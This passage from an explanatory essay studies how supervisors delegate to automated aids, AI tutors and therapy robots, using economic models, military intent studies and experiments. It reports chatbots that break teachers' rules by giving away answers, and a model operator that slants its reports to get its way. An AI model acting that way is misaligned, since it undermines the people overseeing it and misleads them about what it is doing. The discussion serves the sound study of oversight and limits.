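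Keeping the final choice gives a supervisor only limited protection against bad advice. Parasuraman, Barnes and Cosenzo report an experiment by Rovira and colleagues in which participants picked the most dangerous enemy unit and a friendly unit to engage it. One version of an automated aid listed possible pairings with facts such as distances. Three other versions ranked the pairings, offered the best three, or named a single best one. The participants always made the final choice. Correct recommendations improved accuracy and saved time, but wrong ones sharply reduced accuracy in all three versions that gave advice. Accuracy did not fall this way with the plain list.

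The damage was greater when the aid was right 80 per cent of the time than when it was right 60 per cent of the time. Parasuraman, Barnes and Cosenzo attribute this to over-reliance, since people stop checking a mostly reliable aid when they rarely catch it in an error. A supervisor who keeps a decision but receives a recommendation therefore lets the aid make part of that decision. For the few decisions she most wants to keep, she should ask for only the facts and options.

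### Sorting decisions by timescale

In 1985 the Dutch psychologist John Michon divided driving into three levels. Many researchers have since used them to split work between drivers and machines. At the strategic level, the driver chooses a destination and a route, which can take minutes or longer. At the tactical level, she overtakes, turns, or picks a gap in the traffic, over a few seconds. At the operational level, she steers and brakes, often in less than a second and without thinking. Choices at one level create the tasks of the level below. For example, if she takes the motorway, she will have to merge, and merging requires particular steering movements.

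Suppose a woman has to travel 40 kilometres to a hospital appointment. If she takes a taxi, she keeps the strategic level and hands the tactical and operational levels to the driver. If she drives a car with cruise control and lane keeping, she keeps the strategic and tactical levels and hands over part of the operational level. Both divisions are practical because each party can keep up with the decisions it has to make.

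Based on these levels, a sensible default is for the supervisor to keep the slow decisions. But a decision's level is a poor guide to its importance. An emergency stop takes half a second and can matter more than the choice of route. The levels also affect one another in both directions. For example, ice under the wheels is a reason to take a different road, so if the taxi driver steers and the passenger picks the route, the driver has to tell the passenger about the ice.

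Erik Hollnagel and David Woods built their extended control model around these connections in a 2005 book. They describe four control loops that run at the same time. In the outermost, targeting, a driver sets a goal, such as arriving by ten. In monitoring, she follows her progress and the state of the car and the traffic. In regulating, she carries out manoeuvres such as overtaking, and in tracking she holds her speed and her place in the lane. Each loop supplies targets to the loops inside it.

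An experienced driver gives almost no attention to staying in her lane (tracking) until something disturbs it. In a strong crosswind, she has to concentrate on it and may miss her exit because she has stopped monitoring her progress. A disturbance in a fast loop can likewise disrupt a slow decision that the supervisor meant to keep. This is a reason to hand the fast loops to the operator, if the operator is reliable.

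A supervisor who hands over the inner loops also loses the information she picked up while running them, so she needs another source for it. The teacher who no longer writes the messages, for example, might ask for a short list of the mistakes each pupil makes most often.

### What a limit is worth when aims differ

Both models assume that everyone in the car wants to reach the same place. Economists have studied what happens when the parties' aims differ, starting with Bengt Holmström's work on delegation in the late 1970s. In their models, the operator knows the situation but the supervisor doesn't, and the supervisor can't reward the operator for choosing well. In *Optimal delegation* (Alonso and Matouschek, 2008), the supervisor instead commits to a set of permitted decisions, and the operator picks the one it prefers.

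Suppose the decision is how much help the tutor gives with an exercise. Let $s$ be the amount the pupil needs, which is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. Only the tutor can see $s$. The teacher wants the help given, $a$, to equal $s$, but the tutor tends to give $s + b$, perhaps because its developers trained it on ratings from pupils who enjoyed easy answers. The teacher's loss is the squared error, $(a-s)^2$, so doubling the error quadruples the loss.

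If the teacher gives a fixed command, her best choice is $a = 1/2$ for every exercise, and her average loss is

$$\int_0^1 \left(\tfrac12 - s\right)^2 ds = \tfrac{1}{12} \approx 0.083$$

If she gives the tutor full freedom, it is always off by $b$, and she loses $b^2$. Or she can set a cap $c$ and let the tutor choose any amount of help up to it. The tutor reaches the cap whenever $s + b$ is at least $c$, which means whenever the pupil's need lies between $c - b$ and 1. The best single amount of help for those pupils is their average need, so the best cap satisfies

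$$c = \frac{(c - b) + 1}{2}, \quad \text{which gives} \quad c = 1 - b$$

With this cap, the tutor is off by $b$ when $s$ is below $1 - 2b$, and by some amount between $-b$ and $b$ otherwise. For $b$ up to 1/2, the average loss is

$$b^2(1-2b) + \tfrac{2}{3}b^3 = b^2 - \tfrac{4}{3}b^3$$

| Difference in aims, $b$ | Fixed command | Full freedom | Best cap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.083 | 0.010 | 0.009 |
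| 0.25 | 0.083 | 0.063 | 0.042 |
| 0.40 | 0.083 | 0.160 | 0.075 |
| 0.50 | 0.083 | 0.250 | 0.083 |

At $b = 0.25$, the best cap is 0.75. A pupil who needs 0.9 would get 1.15 from an unrestricted tutor but gets 0.75 under the cap, so the error shrinks from 0.25 to 0.15. A pupil who needs 0.3 gets 0.55 with or without the cap. The cap prevents the most excessive help but doesn't change the tutor's ordinary tendency to help too much.

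At $b = 0.4$, full freedom is almost twice as bad as a fixed command, but freedom under a cap is better than both. A supervisor may therefore gain by delegating to an operator she could not trust with full freedom, as long as she can set a limit. This gain shrinks as their aims diverge. At $b = 0.5$, the best cap falls to 0.5 and the tutor always reaches it, so the cap is equivalent to a fixed command.

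Alonso and Matouschek show that the best set of permitted decisions is a single range when the supervisor's and operator's preferences are sufficiently aligned. If the operator's bias changes a lot with the situation, the best set can instead be two options with nothing allowed between them.

The teacher might also ask the tutor how much help a pupil needs and then decide for herself. *Authority and Communication in Organizations* (Dessein, 2002) compares this with delegation and finds that the supervisor should delegate unless the conflict of aims is large relative to her uncertainty. A tutor that wants to give more help than the teacher would has a reason to exaggerate, so she discounts its reports and cannot believe precise ones. In a standard model of such reports, with $b = 0.1$, the tutor can credibly report only whether the need is below or above 0.3. The teacher then gives 0.15 or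 0.65 and loses 0.031 on average, about three times her loss when the tutor has full freedom. At $b = 0.25$ she cannot believe any report and does no better than with the fixed command.

This argument applies only if the operator slants its reports to get its way. With a tutor that helps too much but reports honestly, the teacher would do better to ask for its report, given enough time.

Dessein also considers letting the operator propose an action while the supervisor keeps a veto. He finds that keeping the veto typically leaves the supervisor worse off, unless the conflict between their aims is extreme. This is only a partial argument against per-action approval, because people who approve a coding agent's commands are mostly guarding against mistakes. The operator in these models knows the situation perfectly, so it never makes any.

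The numbers in the table also assume that the teacher knows $b$, but for an AI agent nobody may have measured it. If she believes it is 0.1 when it is 0.4, she sets the cap at 0.9 and loses 0.102, which is worse than a fixed command. If she makes the opposite mistake and sets the cap at 0.6 for a tutor whose bias is only 0.1, she loses 0.027, which is three times the minimum but still far better than the command. In this example, a supervisor who is unsure about the operator's aims does better to start with a tight limit.

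The model also covers only one decision, while a tutor makes 40 in a lesson and the early ones change what the pupil needs later. *Relational Delegation* (Alonso and Matouschek, 2004) studies a repeated version in which the same supervisor faces a series of operators who each make one decision. It finds that freedom up to a threshold is still best when the bias is small, but does not show whether this is also best for a tutor whose own decisions affect later ones.

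Finally, the cap has to work every time. The Airbus computers enforce theirs on every movement of the stick. A sentence in a tutor's instructions may work most of the time, but the calculation does not apply when it fails.

### Calling a play

Real settings include more than a number on a scale. In *Delegation Architectures*, Miller lists five things a supervisor can give a human or machine subordinate. The last column below shows how they apply to the tutor.

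| The supervisor gives | The subordinate's duty | Example for the AI tutor |
|---|---|---|
| A goal | Reach it by any available means, or report that it can't | The pupil can add fractions with unlike denominators |
| A plan | Follow the steps whatever the outcome, or report that it can't | Test questions, then a worked example, then exercises |
| A prohibition | Avoid the action or situation, or report that it can't | No full solution before two attempts |
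| A requirement | Include the action or situation, or report that it can't | At least one word problem |
| A policy | Choose whatever scores best by the supervisor's values | Understanding matters more than finishing the set |

Prohibitions are limits in the sense used so far. A policy suits a supervisor who must give instructions well in advance and can't list the situations that will arise. The duty to report matters as much as the instruction, because if a subordinate does its best with an impossible task and doesn't say so, the supervisor will believe her setting took effect.

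Miller and Parasuraman built these ideas into an interface called Playbook, named after a sports team's book of rehearsed moves. A coach calls a play by name, and the players work out the details on the field. In one prototype for planning missions with unmanned combat aircraft, the supervisor first chooses a play such as "Airfield Denial", an attack on an enemy airfield. The software already has the outline of such a mission, which consists of an approach, an attack and a return, plus an attack on air defences if needed. The supervisor then specifies the target, the home base, a staging point and a rendezvous point.

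She can then press "Finish Plan" and let an automated planner work out the rest, or she can open any part and specify more, such as whether the aircraft approach in formation, what altitudes they may use after take-off, or which waypoints they follow. Miller reports that a workable plan for several aircraft could take as few as five selections. The planner also checks the supervisor's choices and alerts her when they are incompatible, for example when the target is too far away for the fuel on board.

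The supervisor chooses how much to delegate each time and can delegate different amounts for different parts of one mission. The prototype supported only plans and requirements. Miller thought that supporting goals would need a small change to how the software represented tasks, and that supporting prohibitions would need an even smaller one.

A play works only if both sides understand its terms the same way. Young and Kott (2016), in *A Survey of Research on Control of Teams of Small Robots*, imagine a soldier who leaves a squad of robots to guard a building and tells them to watch a shed at the back. The robots' map may show walls and obstacles without labelling any of them as a shed, or it may not cover that side of the building yet. Young and Kott contrast calling plays with giving each robot its own task, and suggest combining the two. The soldier would start with a play and redirect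 a single robot when something unexpected happens.

*A flexible delegation-type interface enhances system performance in human supervision* (Parasuraman, Galster and colleagues, 2005) tested that combination in RoboFlag, a simulated game of capture the flag. Each participant supervised up to eight robots against an opposing team of the same size. Depending on the experiment, participants could set the robots' waypoints by hand, call automated plays, or do both.

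In the first experiment, participants using the delegation interface completed more missions successfully, and in less time, when they couldn't predict whether the opponent would attack or defend. In the second, participants did better when they could choose freely between plays and manual control than with a more restricted interface, though their workload was slightly higher. The third compared eight interfaces that differed in how abstract the commands were and in whether a play could be assigned to one robot or several. The flexible interfaces gave better results with four robots, but not with eight.

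For a designer, the most important result from Parasuraman and colleagues is the last one, that giving people more ways to divide the work no longer helped past a certain fleet size. A likely explanation is that choosing how to delegate also takes attention, and a person with eight robots has little to spare. The evidence comes from a simple game, and Parasuraman, Barnes and Cosenzo later called it preliminary. They doubted that anyone yet knew whether the benefits would hold under high workload and stress.

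Software can decide how much the supervisor delegates. Parasuraman, Barnes and Cosenzo describe a simulation in which participants supervised an aircraft and a ground vehicle, answered messages, and watched a map for changes. In one condition, the software began identifying targets for participants only if they were noticing fewer than half of the changes. These participants went on to notice more changes than those who got the software's help regardless of their performance. Both groups did better than participants who had no help.

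The drawback is that the supervisor no longer fully controls who does what, and a division of labour that shifts by itself can surprise them, as autopilots surprised pilots by changing mode. Parasuraman, Barnes and Cosenzo suggest that early systems should ask permission before taking over a task, or announce that they will do so unless the person objects. They make an exception for specific safety responses, which may have to happen before a crew can consent.

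### Stating a goal that survives surprise

Every play and plan eventually meets a situation its author did not expect. Shattuck and Woods cite a 1987 field study of technicians who solved problems with an expert system, a program that applies rules collected from specialists. In 78 per cent of cases, the correct path to a solution departed from the prepared procedure. They also cite research on nuclear power plants, which found that when conditions changed, some operators kept following a procedure that no longer fitted, while others improvised without knowing enough to reach the goal.

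Armies try to prevent both failures with a statement of commander's intent, which tells subordinates the purpose of an operation as well as what to do. The Modern War Institute, a research centre at the US military academy at West Point, gives the simple example of an order to take a hill to provide cover for the unit below. Because the order states its purpose, a platoon that finds the hill impassable can look for another place from which to cover the unit. If the unit has already moved on, the platoon knows that the hill may no longer be worth taking.

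The institute warns against giving a subordinate two goals of equal rank, such as taking the hill and losing no soldiers. The subordinate has to guess which matters more, and takes the blame for guessing wrong. The institute recommends ranking priorities strictly. Teachers create the same problem if they tell an AI tutor to finish the exercise set and to make sure the pupil understands, since the tutor will have to choose between the two when a pupil is slow.

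Intent does not remove the need for coordination. In the 1956 Sinai campaign, the Israeli general Moshe Dayan gave his commanders an objective and a direction of advance, and told them not to ask for more men or vehicles. At one point, one brigade watched while two others fought to capture an objective. Shattuck and Woods describe a general trade-off in which detailed plans make it harder for local actors to adapt, and loose plans make their actions less likely to fit together.

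They also tested how well commanders communicate their intent. Four US Army battalion commanders each wrote an operation order, with a statement of intent, for a simulated battle. Each one's four company commanders planned their own parts and briefed them back to him. The researchers then invented two surprises for each battalion. In one, the enemy or the terrain kept a company from carrying out its specific task, although it could still serve the battalion's larger objective. In the other, the company succeeded more easily than planned and had to decide what to do next. Each battalion commander said what he would expect his subordinates to do. The company commanders, who did not hear his answer, talked through their own decisions on video, and he judged whether they matched his intent.

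Sixteen company commanders each faced two surprises, making 32 decisions in all, and the battalion commanders accepted 17 of them (53 per cent). Shattuck and Woods removed three of these because the company commander had misread the information and matched the battalion commander's decision by luck. They removed three more because the decision differed substantially from the battalion commander's own, although he had accepted it as "thinking along the right lines". That left 11 of 32, or 34 per cent.

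The lower figure may be too harsh. Stating intent is meant to let a subordinate find his own way to the goal, so a different action that his commander approves of looks like a success. Removing only the lucky matches leaves 14 of 32, or 44 per cent. The study also had no comparison group without an intent statement, so it can't show whether the statements helped. Still, these were professional officers in an organisation that works hard at communicating intent, and even on the most generous of the three counts they failed to match their commanders' intent in almost half of the decisions.

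The officers who succeeded began by working out where friendly and enemy forces were. They referred to the order and its statement of intent, and recognised that they had to coordinate with neighbouring units. Those who failed generally didn't mention the intent. Some stuck to their assigned task when an event nearby had put the larger goal at risk, and a few refused to act until they had more information. One chose a move that his company did not have time to complete. A better statement of intent would not have helped him, because his mistake was tactical.

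A teacher who asks an AI tutor to give a pupil practice in adding fractions can also explain that the pupil needs it to follow Thursday's lesson on probability. If the tutor discovers that the pupil can't find a common multiple, it then has a reason to spend the session on that. Before the session, the teacher can write two or three awkward situations, note what she would want the tutor to do in each, and see how it responds. If its answers differ from hers, she can reword the goal and try again. If they still differ, she should keep that decision for herself.

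## Setting goals, difficulty and content in teaching and therapy

A teacher usually sets a goal for an AI tutor by typing it into a form. Software adds her words to the language model's system prompt, and the pupil then talks to the tutor alone. Her control over the lesson therefore depends on how the model interprets and follows a few paragraphs of text.

### From a form to a system prompt

*Will It Teach as Intended?* (Riahi, Li and colleagues, 2026) studied a web tool that teachers use to build their own chatbots. The tool has two main text boxes, "Purpose" for what the chatbot is for and "Rules" for how it should behave. Teachers can also give the chatbot a character and a tone of voice, and set four sliders (confidence, transparency, formality and assertiveness) to low, medium or high. An administrator has already written an instruction for each position of each slider. The tool combines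 the instructions for the chosen positions with the purpose and rules in one block, which it places before the conversation so far and the pupil's latest question.

For the fractions tutor, the block might contain a purpose (help the pupil add fractions with unlike denominators), a rule (no full solution before two attempts) and a sentence from the formality slider (use everyday language). The settings $\theta$ are now prose, which the model rereads before every reply.

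Course material reaches the model differently, through a search. The tool cuts each uploaded file into pieces of 1,000 characters that overlap by 200, so that a sentence cut off at the end of one piece usually appears whole in the next. It turns each piece into a list of 384 numbers that represents its meaning. When a pupil asks a question, the tool turns the question into numbers in the same way and gives the model the pieces whose numbers are most similar. A worksheet therefore affects a reply only if the teacher has switched the search on and the search finds the relevant piece.

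Other tools differ mainly in the fields on the form. *ELEVATE* (Stacchio, Giordano and colleagues, 2026) describes a tutor with an animated face, for which the teacher chooses an aim (such as explanation, practice or assessment), a topic, a grade level, a tone and a length of reply. The software turns these choices into prompt templates and rules, so that the framing of the lesson does not depend on how a pupil words a request. The researchers measured how fast the system responds but did not measure learning.

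In *LLteacher* (Furfaro and Mosciatti, 2025), the instructor of a statistics course enters a homework problem, its solution and some guidance. Through the guidance, the instructor can direct the model to help students recall what they have learned or to lead them towards something new. In one example, the model leads students to the bootstrap, a way of measuring uncertainty by resampling the data, before any lecture has covered it. The model is given the solution but instructed not to give it to students. The published conversations are simulated, so they illustrate the design but don't test it.

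All three tools express at least some of the teacher's limits in the same kind of text as her goals, so the model may not always follow those limits.

### Twenty-seven teachers and their chatbots

Riahi and colleagues measured how closely chatbots follow such instructions. In the summer of 2026 they ran workshops in two US states for 27 middle-school teachers, about two-thirds of whom taught science. After a 20-minute introduction, the teachers had about an hour to build a chatbot and test it by writing to it as a pupil might. Group interviews followed.

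The teachers used the two text boxes for somewhat different things. In the purpose box, 21 described a task or objective, such as planning a life-science experiment. In the rules box, 24 described a teaching strategy, such as guiding pupils step by step. Fourteen teachers included limits, such as a ban on direct answers, in their rules, and six included them in their purposes. One teacher made two versions of a chatbot, a tutor for beginners and a coach for experienced pupils that would prompt more and answer less.

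The tests produced 290 exchanges. Riahi and colleagues rated each reply from 1 to 4 on four criteria, combined the ratings for each chatbot, and counted a 3 or 4 as a pass.

| Criterion | What the reply had to match | Chatbots that passed | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Responsiveness | The teacher's test message | 24 of 27 (88.9%) | 3.67 |
| Persona | The chosen character and tone | 22 of 27 (81.5%) | 3.48 |
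| Rules | The text in the rules box | 19 of 27 (70.4%) | 3.26 |
| Purpose | The text in the purpose box | 16 of 27 (59.3%) | 3.00 |

Most of the chatbots answered the question and stayed in character, but fewer did what their teachers had built them to do. A teacher who tries one out for a few minutes could easily miss this, because a fluent, friendly reply makes the chatbot seem to be working as intended.

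A language model, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, did the rating. Two of the researchers had first settled the meaning of each score on 16 examples, and they then compared the model's ratings with their own on 58 exchanges. They measured agreement with a weighted kappa,

$$\kappa = 1 - \frac{\text{observed disagreement}}{\text{disagreement expected by chance}}$$

in which a gap of one point between two ratings counts as 1/9, a gap of two as 4/9 and a gap of three as 1. Perfect agreement gives a kappa of 1, and agreement no better than chance gives 0. The overall figure was 0.81 at first and 0.88 after the researchers had improved their instructions to the model. Both figures may be too high. The researchers checked the improvement on the same 58 exchanges that had prompted it, and they reviewed the model's scores and reasons as they went, which could have drawn their own ratings towards the model's.

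The definitions of the scores matter more than the agreement. To score 3 for purpose, a reply had to cover most of the chatbot's stated purpose. A reply that covered only one part scored 2 and failed. Suppose a chatbot is meant to help pupils form a hypothesis, plan an experiment and draw a graph. If the teacher asks about hypotheses, even an excellent answer would cover only one of the three parts and fail. Riahi and colleagues suggest that a broad goal is harder to reflect in a single reply than a rule is. The 59.3 per cent figure therefore probably understates how many of the chatbots served their purpose.

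The score for rules is too lenient in one respect. A reply that follows most of the rules earns a 3, so a tutor that follows four out of five can pass even if the rule it breaks is the ban on giving away the answer. A smaller problem is that the persona score covers all 27 chatbots, although three of the teachers had not specified a persona.

With so few chatbots, the percentages are also imprecise. The 95 per cent confidence interval is about 41 to 75 per cent for purpose and about 72 to 96 per cent for responsiveness. The difference between those two is probably real, but rules and purpose differ by only three chatbots, and their order might change with another group of teachers. The results also combine chatbots that used different language models, since teachers could choose from six. One teacher found that the same instruction not to give the answer worked with one model but not with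 another.

The study has no results for the sliders because teachers were not asked to change them in the workshops. In the interviews, one teacher said they had not understood what the sliders were supposed to do.

Teachers also wrote all the test messages. A teacher knows the material and stops after an hour, while a 12-year-old who wants to finish his homework may ask for the answer in five different ways over several weeks. Riahi and colleagues acknowledge that longer and less predictable conversations could reveal failures that their workshops did not.

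### What to check before pupils use the tutor

A teacher can avoid both problems by the way she scores her own tests. She should judge the goal over a whole conversation, since no single reply has to serve the whole goal. She should also test each limit separately and count the breaches, because a good average can hide a serious breach.

One group in the workshops tested a chatbot about the water cycle with a question on the subject and another off it. The chatbot answered the first and declined the second. That is the right kind of test, but one attempt reveals very little about a limit that holds most of the time. Suppose the fractions tutor gives in to 5 per cent of requests for the full solution. If the teacher makes ten such requests, the chance that she sees no failure is

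$$0.95^{10} \approx 0.60$$

She would need about 60 requests to bring that chance down to 5 per cent. If a tenth of the 1,200 messages in a lesson come from pupils who want the answer, the tutor will give away about six solutions.

Few teachers will send 60 test messages for every limit, so they should concentrate on the limits where a breach would do the most harm. They have to test the same model their pupils will use, and they should repeat the tests after they change a rule or the school changes the model. They can write the messages their pupils would write, including rude ones and ones that falsely claim two attempts.

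Developers can enforce some limits with ordinary software instead of the prompt. The software could count a pupil's attempts and compare each draft reply with the stored answer. If the answer were 5/6, it would block any draft containing 5/6 before the pupil's second attempt, much as an Airbus limits the effect of an excessive pull on the stick. This works for numerical answers, though it would occasionally block a harmless mention of 5/6. It doesn't work for a rule like "leave the thinking to the pupil", because only a reader can judge whether a reply follows it.

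Limits of this kind can matter for learning. Furfaro and Mosciatti cite an experiment by Bastani and colleagues in high-school mathematics, in which pupils with access to GPT-4 did better in practice sessions than pupils who never had it, but worse after losing access. The experiment, with nearly a thousand pupils in Turkey, also included a version whose prompt contained teachers' hints and an instruction not to give answers away. Pupils who practised with this version did about as well in the later exam as those who had practised without AI, so the limits largely prevented the harm but did not improve exam results.

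### Who sets the difficulty

A teacher can choose the difficulty herself, let an algorithm adjust it after each answer, or set a range for the algorithm to stay within. The algorithm can adjust the difficulty faster than she can, but it uses only the pupil's answers.

Take a scale of difficulty from 1 to 10, and a rule that raises the level by 0.25 after a right answer and lowers it by 1 after a wrong one. If a pupil answers correctly with probability $p$, the level stops drifting when the average rise equals the average fall:

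$$0.25\,p = 1 \cdot (1 - p), \quad \text{which gives} \quad p = 0.8$$

The rule therefore finds the level at which this pupil gets about 80 per cent of the questions right. Hearing tests use similar rules to find the faintest sound a person can detect. If the two steps were equal, the pupil would end up failing half the questions. The step sizes determine the success rate, so if the teacher can't see them in the software, its developer has chosen that rate for her.

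Now suppose the teacher allows levels from 3 to 6, because fractions start at level 3 and the class won't reach the material at level 7 until next month. If $\Delta_t$ is the change after answer $t$, the rule becomes

$$d_{t+1} = \min(\max(d_t + \Delta_t,\ 3),\ 6)$$

A pupil who starts at level 4 has a bad ten minutes:

| Answer | Level without a range | Level within 3 to 6 |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 4.00 | 4.00 |
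| Right | 4.25 | 4.25 |
| Right | 4.50 | 4.50 |
| Wrong | 3.50 | 3.50 |
| Right | 3.75 | 3.75 |
| Wrong | 2.75 | 3.00 |
| Wrong | 1.75 | 3.00 |

Without the range, six answers are enough to take the pupil out of fractions. The range keeps him at level 3, where he may get far fewer than 80 per cent of the questions right. The algorithm can no longer do what it was built to do. The tutor should report this to the teacher, as a human subordinate should report an impossible order, so that she can find out whether he needs help, an easier topic or a rest.

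The range also helps when a pupil prefers easy questions. One deliberate mistake cancels four correct answers, so he can lower the difficulty quickly if he works out the rule. The teacher can't stop him from trying, but she can set the lowest difficulty he can reach.

A small experiment by Corbalan, Kester and van Merriënboer (2008) compared some of these arrangements. 55 health-science students worked through tasks on a computer. For only some of them, the program adapted the difficulty and the amount of support to their performance and reported effort. The program either picked each task or let the student choose from a selection. Adapting the tasks made learning more efficient, and letting students choose made them more involved in the work. The result supports adapting the difficulty, but because the program set the bounds, it does not show whether a teacher would set better ones.

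### Homework between therapy sessions

Art therapists face a problem similar to the teacher's. They often ask clients to draw something between sessions and to write or talk about it, but nobody is there to guide them. *TherAIssist* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) presents a system for these assignments. The therapist first tailors the homework and the principles that guide a conversational agent. The client then makes a picture with the help of an image-generating AI and discusses it with the agent. Afterwards, the therapist can look through an AI-compiled history of the pictures and conversations.

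In a 30-day field study with 24 clients and five therapists, the therapists put their own principles and personal style into the agents. They later used the homework history to understand how clients had been feeling and to find topics for the next session. This arrangement fits the division by timescale well, because therapists decide what clients should work on each week, while the agents can respond when therapists are unavailable, such as late at night.

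Liu and colleagues studied how such a system would support homework and collaboration. Their field study can describe this, but it can't show whether the clients' mental health improved more than it would have with ordinary homework. A reply that hurts someone in distress is also hard to undo. A therapist who delegates these conversations therefore needs to define when the agent must stop and direct the client to a person, a limit that matters more than any the tutor sets.

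### Supervised autonomy with autistic children

Researchers have used robots for more than twenty years to help autistic children practise social skills. In most of the early studies, a hidden person controlled the robot live, a method known as Wizard of Oz. This demands so much of the person's attention that the method could hardly become routine treatment. DREAM, a project funded by the European Union, set out to replace it with supervised autonomy.

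Therapists on the project wrote a step-by-step script for each exercise, which a small humanoid robot called NAO followed. The children practised imitation, taking turns, and joint attention (looking at the same thing as another person). Cameras and depth sensors tracked each child's gaze, movements and expressions, and the software used this data to estimate how well the child was doing and whether he was engaged. If he lost interest, the software paused the script and selected actions meant to regain his attention.

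The script is a setting, but DREAM's therapists also controlled individual actions. They saw the robot's next action on a screen and could block it before the robot performed it, then choose another. This was closer to per-action approval, except that actions went ahead unless a therapist blocked them. The therapists had good reason to keep this veto, because the software identified the children's facial expressions correctly only about 64 per cent of the time under realistic conditions. Another adult also sat with the child to mediate between child and robot, so the therapy did not reduce the number of staff needed.

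DREAM's researchers first tested a remotely controlled robot with 11 children and got mixed results. They then ran a randomised trial of supervised autonomy with 27 children, 21 of whom had finished by the time they reported on it. Both the robot group and the standard therapy group improved at imitation and turn-taking, with no significant difference between them. A trial this small could have missed a fairly large difference.

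Two larger trials followed, which Daniel David of Babeș-Bolyai University in Romania, who had worked on DREAM, published with colleagues in December 2025 as *Efficacy and effectiveness of robot-assisted therapy for autism spectrum disorder*. According to HealthDay's *Robot assisted therapy beneficial for children with autism* (2026), 69 children with an average age of 4.4 had 12 sessions in a clinic in the first trial. In the second, 63 children with an average age of 5.9 had five sessions in more ordinary surroundings, with simpler equipment meant for schools and homes. In both trials, robot therapy had outcomes equivalent to those of standard treatment.

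The Star's *Robots are teaching autistic children social skills and it's actually working* (2026) reports that the children in the clinic also smiled and made eye contact more often with the robot. The researchers caution in the article that no group of children went without therapy, so some of the improvement in both groups could have come from growing older or getting used to the tests. The trials compared a robot with a human therapist and did not vary how much control the therapist had over the robot, so they support robot therapy more than any particular way of supervising it.

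### A robot that learns from corrections

DREAM's researchers also looked for a way to reduce the need for the therapist's veto over time. Their method, SPARC (supervised progressively autonomous robot competencies), has no written settings. The robot starts with no behaviour of its own, and a supervisor selects its actions. It soon begins to propose actions based on what she has done in similar situations. She can confirm a proposal, cancel it or choose something else, and if she does nothing, the robot carries it out after a short delay. The robot learns from each of her decisions.

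Senft, Lemaignan and colleagues (2019), in *Teaching robots social autonomy from in situ human guidance*, tested the method with 75 children aged 8 to 10 at two primary schools in Plymouth, England. Each child played a game about food webs on a large touchscreen, with a NAO robot on the other side. The child had to keep ten animals alive by moving them to food they could eat. The robot could encourage the child, explain the rules again, or move an animal towards something it eats. It chose among 655 possible actions in all, using 210 measurements of the game and the child's recent moves.

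The researchers tested the children's knowledge before, during and after four rounds of the game. They divided the children into three groups of 25.

| Condition | Who chose the robot's actions | Average learning gain |
|---|---|---|
| Passive | Nobody; the robot only gave instructions at the start | 0.12 |
| Supervised | The robot proposed and a human teacher decided | 0.11 |
| Autonomous | The robot, using what it had learned from the teacher | 0.14 |

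The gain is the improvement as a share of the maximum possible improvement. The differences in gain between the groups could easily be due to chance. During the game, however, children with a supervised or autonomous robot found more of the correct links between animals and food than those with a passive one. The robot sometimes pointed out a link by moving an animal towards its food, so part of this effect comes from the robot's help.

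The autonomous robot copied the teacher's timing closely. For instance, it congratulated a child about as soon after a successful feeding as she had. However, it used some actions more or less often than she did. It had learned this behavior from 25 sessions totaling a little over three hours.

A robot that gave no help during the game produced the same learning as one under expert guidance, so the knowledge test could hardly have shown whether the autonomous robot tutored well. The test results therefore don't establish that the teacher was no longer needed after those three hours. Senft and colleagues add that a robot with hand-written rules, or even one that acted at random, might have done as well as theirs.

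The teacher's measured workload did not fall. She accepted, rejected and initiated about as many actions in the last sessions as in the first. But she wrote in her diary that the work became easier over time and that she could type notes while supervising. She also wrote that she still tended to stop the robot's suggestions even when they were good. In the early sessions she cancelled nearly every suggestion to be sure of catching the bad ones.

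Senft and colleagues attribute this mostly to the robot proposing actions too often for her to consider each one. The default probably made things worse. When a robot carries out every proposal its supervisor doesn't stop, she has to read each one in time, and a good proposal takes almost as much of her attention as a bad one. These results come from a single teacher, a doctoral student in psychology, and another teacher might have trusted the robot sooner.

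SPARC still has an advantage over a text box because the supervisor demonstrates what she wants instead of describing it. Much of good tutoring, such as when to stay quiet, is hard to describe. The teachers in the American workshops had to put their intentions into words, and their chatbots followed the words imperfectly. The drawback of SPARC is that the supervisor can't read the settings she ends up with. If the robot has learned a bad habit, she has to find it by watching and correct it with more examples.

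### Rehabilitation robots and the feel of the patient

Physical therapy provides the best case against leaving the moment-to-moment work to a machine. After a stroke, a therapist may lift and guide a patient's leg through hundreds of steps in a session, which is exhausting and often injures the therapist. Robots can do the lifting, and in most of these systems the therapist selects a programme and supervises while an algorithm controls the forces on the patient's body. In *Neurorehabilitation robotics*, Hasson, Manczurowsky and colleagues (2023) argue that therapists may have given up too much control.

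A therapist's control over robot-assisted training can be arranged on a continuum by timescale. At the high level, the therapist starts, pauses and stops the training, and changes the programme if, for example, a movement begins to hurt. At the middle level, she intervenes in single movements, for example by deciding when the robot begins each step. At the low level, she controls the force within a step. In one such system, she holds a small handle that follows a scaled-down version of the patient's leg movement, which she feels almost as it happens. If she pushes against the handle, a robot arm pushes the leg in proportion.

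Few systems offer low-level control, and Hasson and colleagues connect this with the disappointing record of rehabilitation robots. They write that after more than thirty years of research and investment, these robots have not convincingly restored more function than conventional therapy. They cite a 2020 clinical guideline that recommends against current forms of robotic treadmill training after stroke, spinal cord injury and brain injury.

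Their main explanation is that a therapist supervising from a control panel has to judge by eye, because she can no longer feel the patient move. With her hands on a leg, she can feel the patient begin to tire or push, and she adjusts her help within the same step. Many systems require her to tune the algorithm to the patient, but she may have to do so without this physical information.

Hasson and colleagues also suspect that the help robots give is too regular. If a robot lifts the leg with the same force at every step, the patient's nervous system learns to expect that force, and when it is removed the patient may step lower than before. A human therapist never gives exactly the same help twice, and this variation might force patients to keep adapting and so help them learn movements that last outside the clinic. Hasson and colleagues present this as a proposal and concede that too much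 variation could do harm.

The record gives their explanation only partial support. The early robots moved patients along a fixed path with strong motors, and patients responded by making less effort. That is a good reason for the poor results, but the fault lay in how the robot helped, and a therapist's touch is only one possible remedy. Engineers have since developed algorithms that assist only as needed. In a simple version, the help on the next step is

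$$h_{t+1} = 0.9\,h_t + 0.2\,e_t$$

where $h_t$ is the force in newtons and $e_t$ is how far, in millimetres, the foot fell short of the target height. If the foot keeps falling 10 millimetres short, the help settles at 20 newtons. Once the patient reaches the target unaided, it shrinks by a tenth with each step and is down to about 7 newtons after ten. The patient can't rest on the robot's help for long, although no therapist has touched the controls.

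Hornby and colleagues (2008) randomly assigned 48 people, all at least six months past a stroke, to 12 sessions of treadmill training with help from either a therapist or a robot. Those helped by a therapist gained more walking speed. But the therapists helped only as much as each patient needed, while the robot guided every step, so the larger gain could have come from either having a human helper or getting less help.

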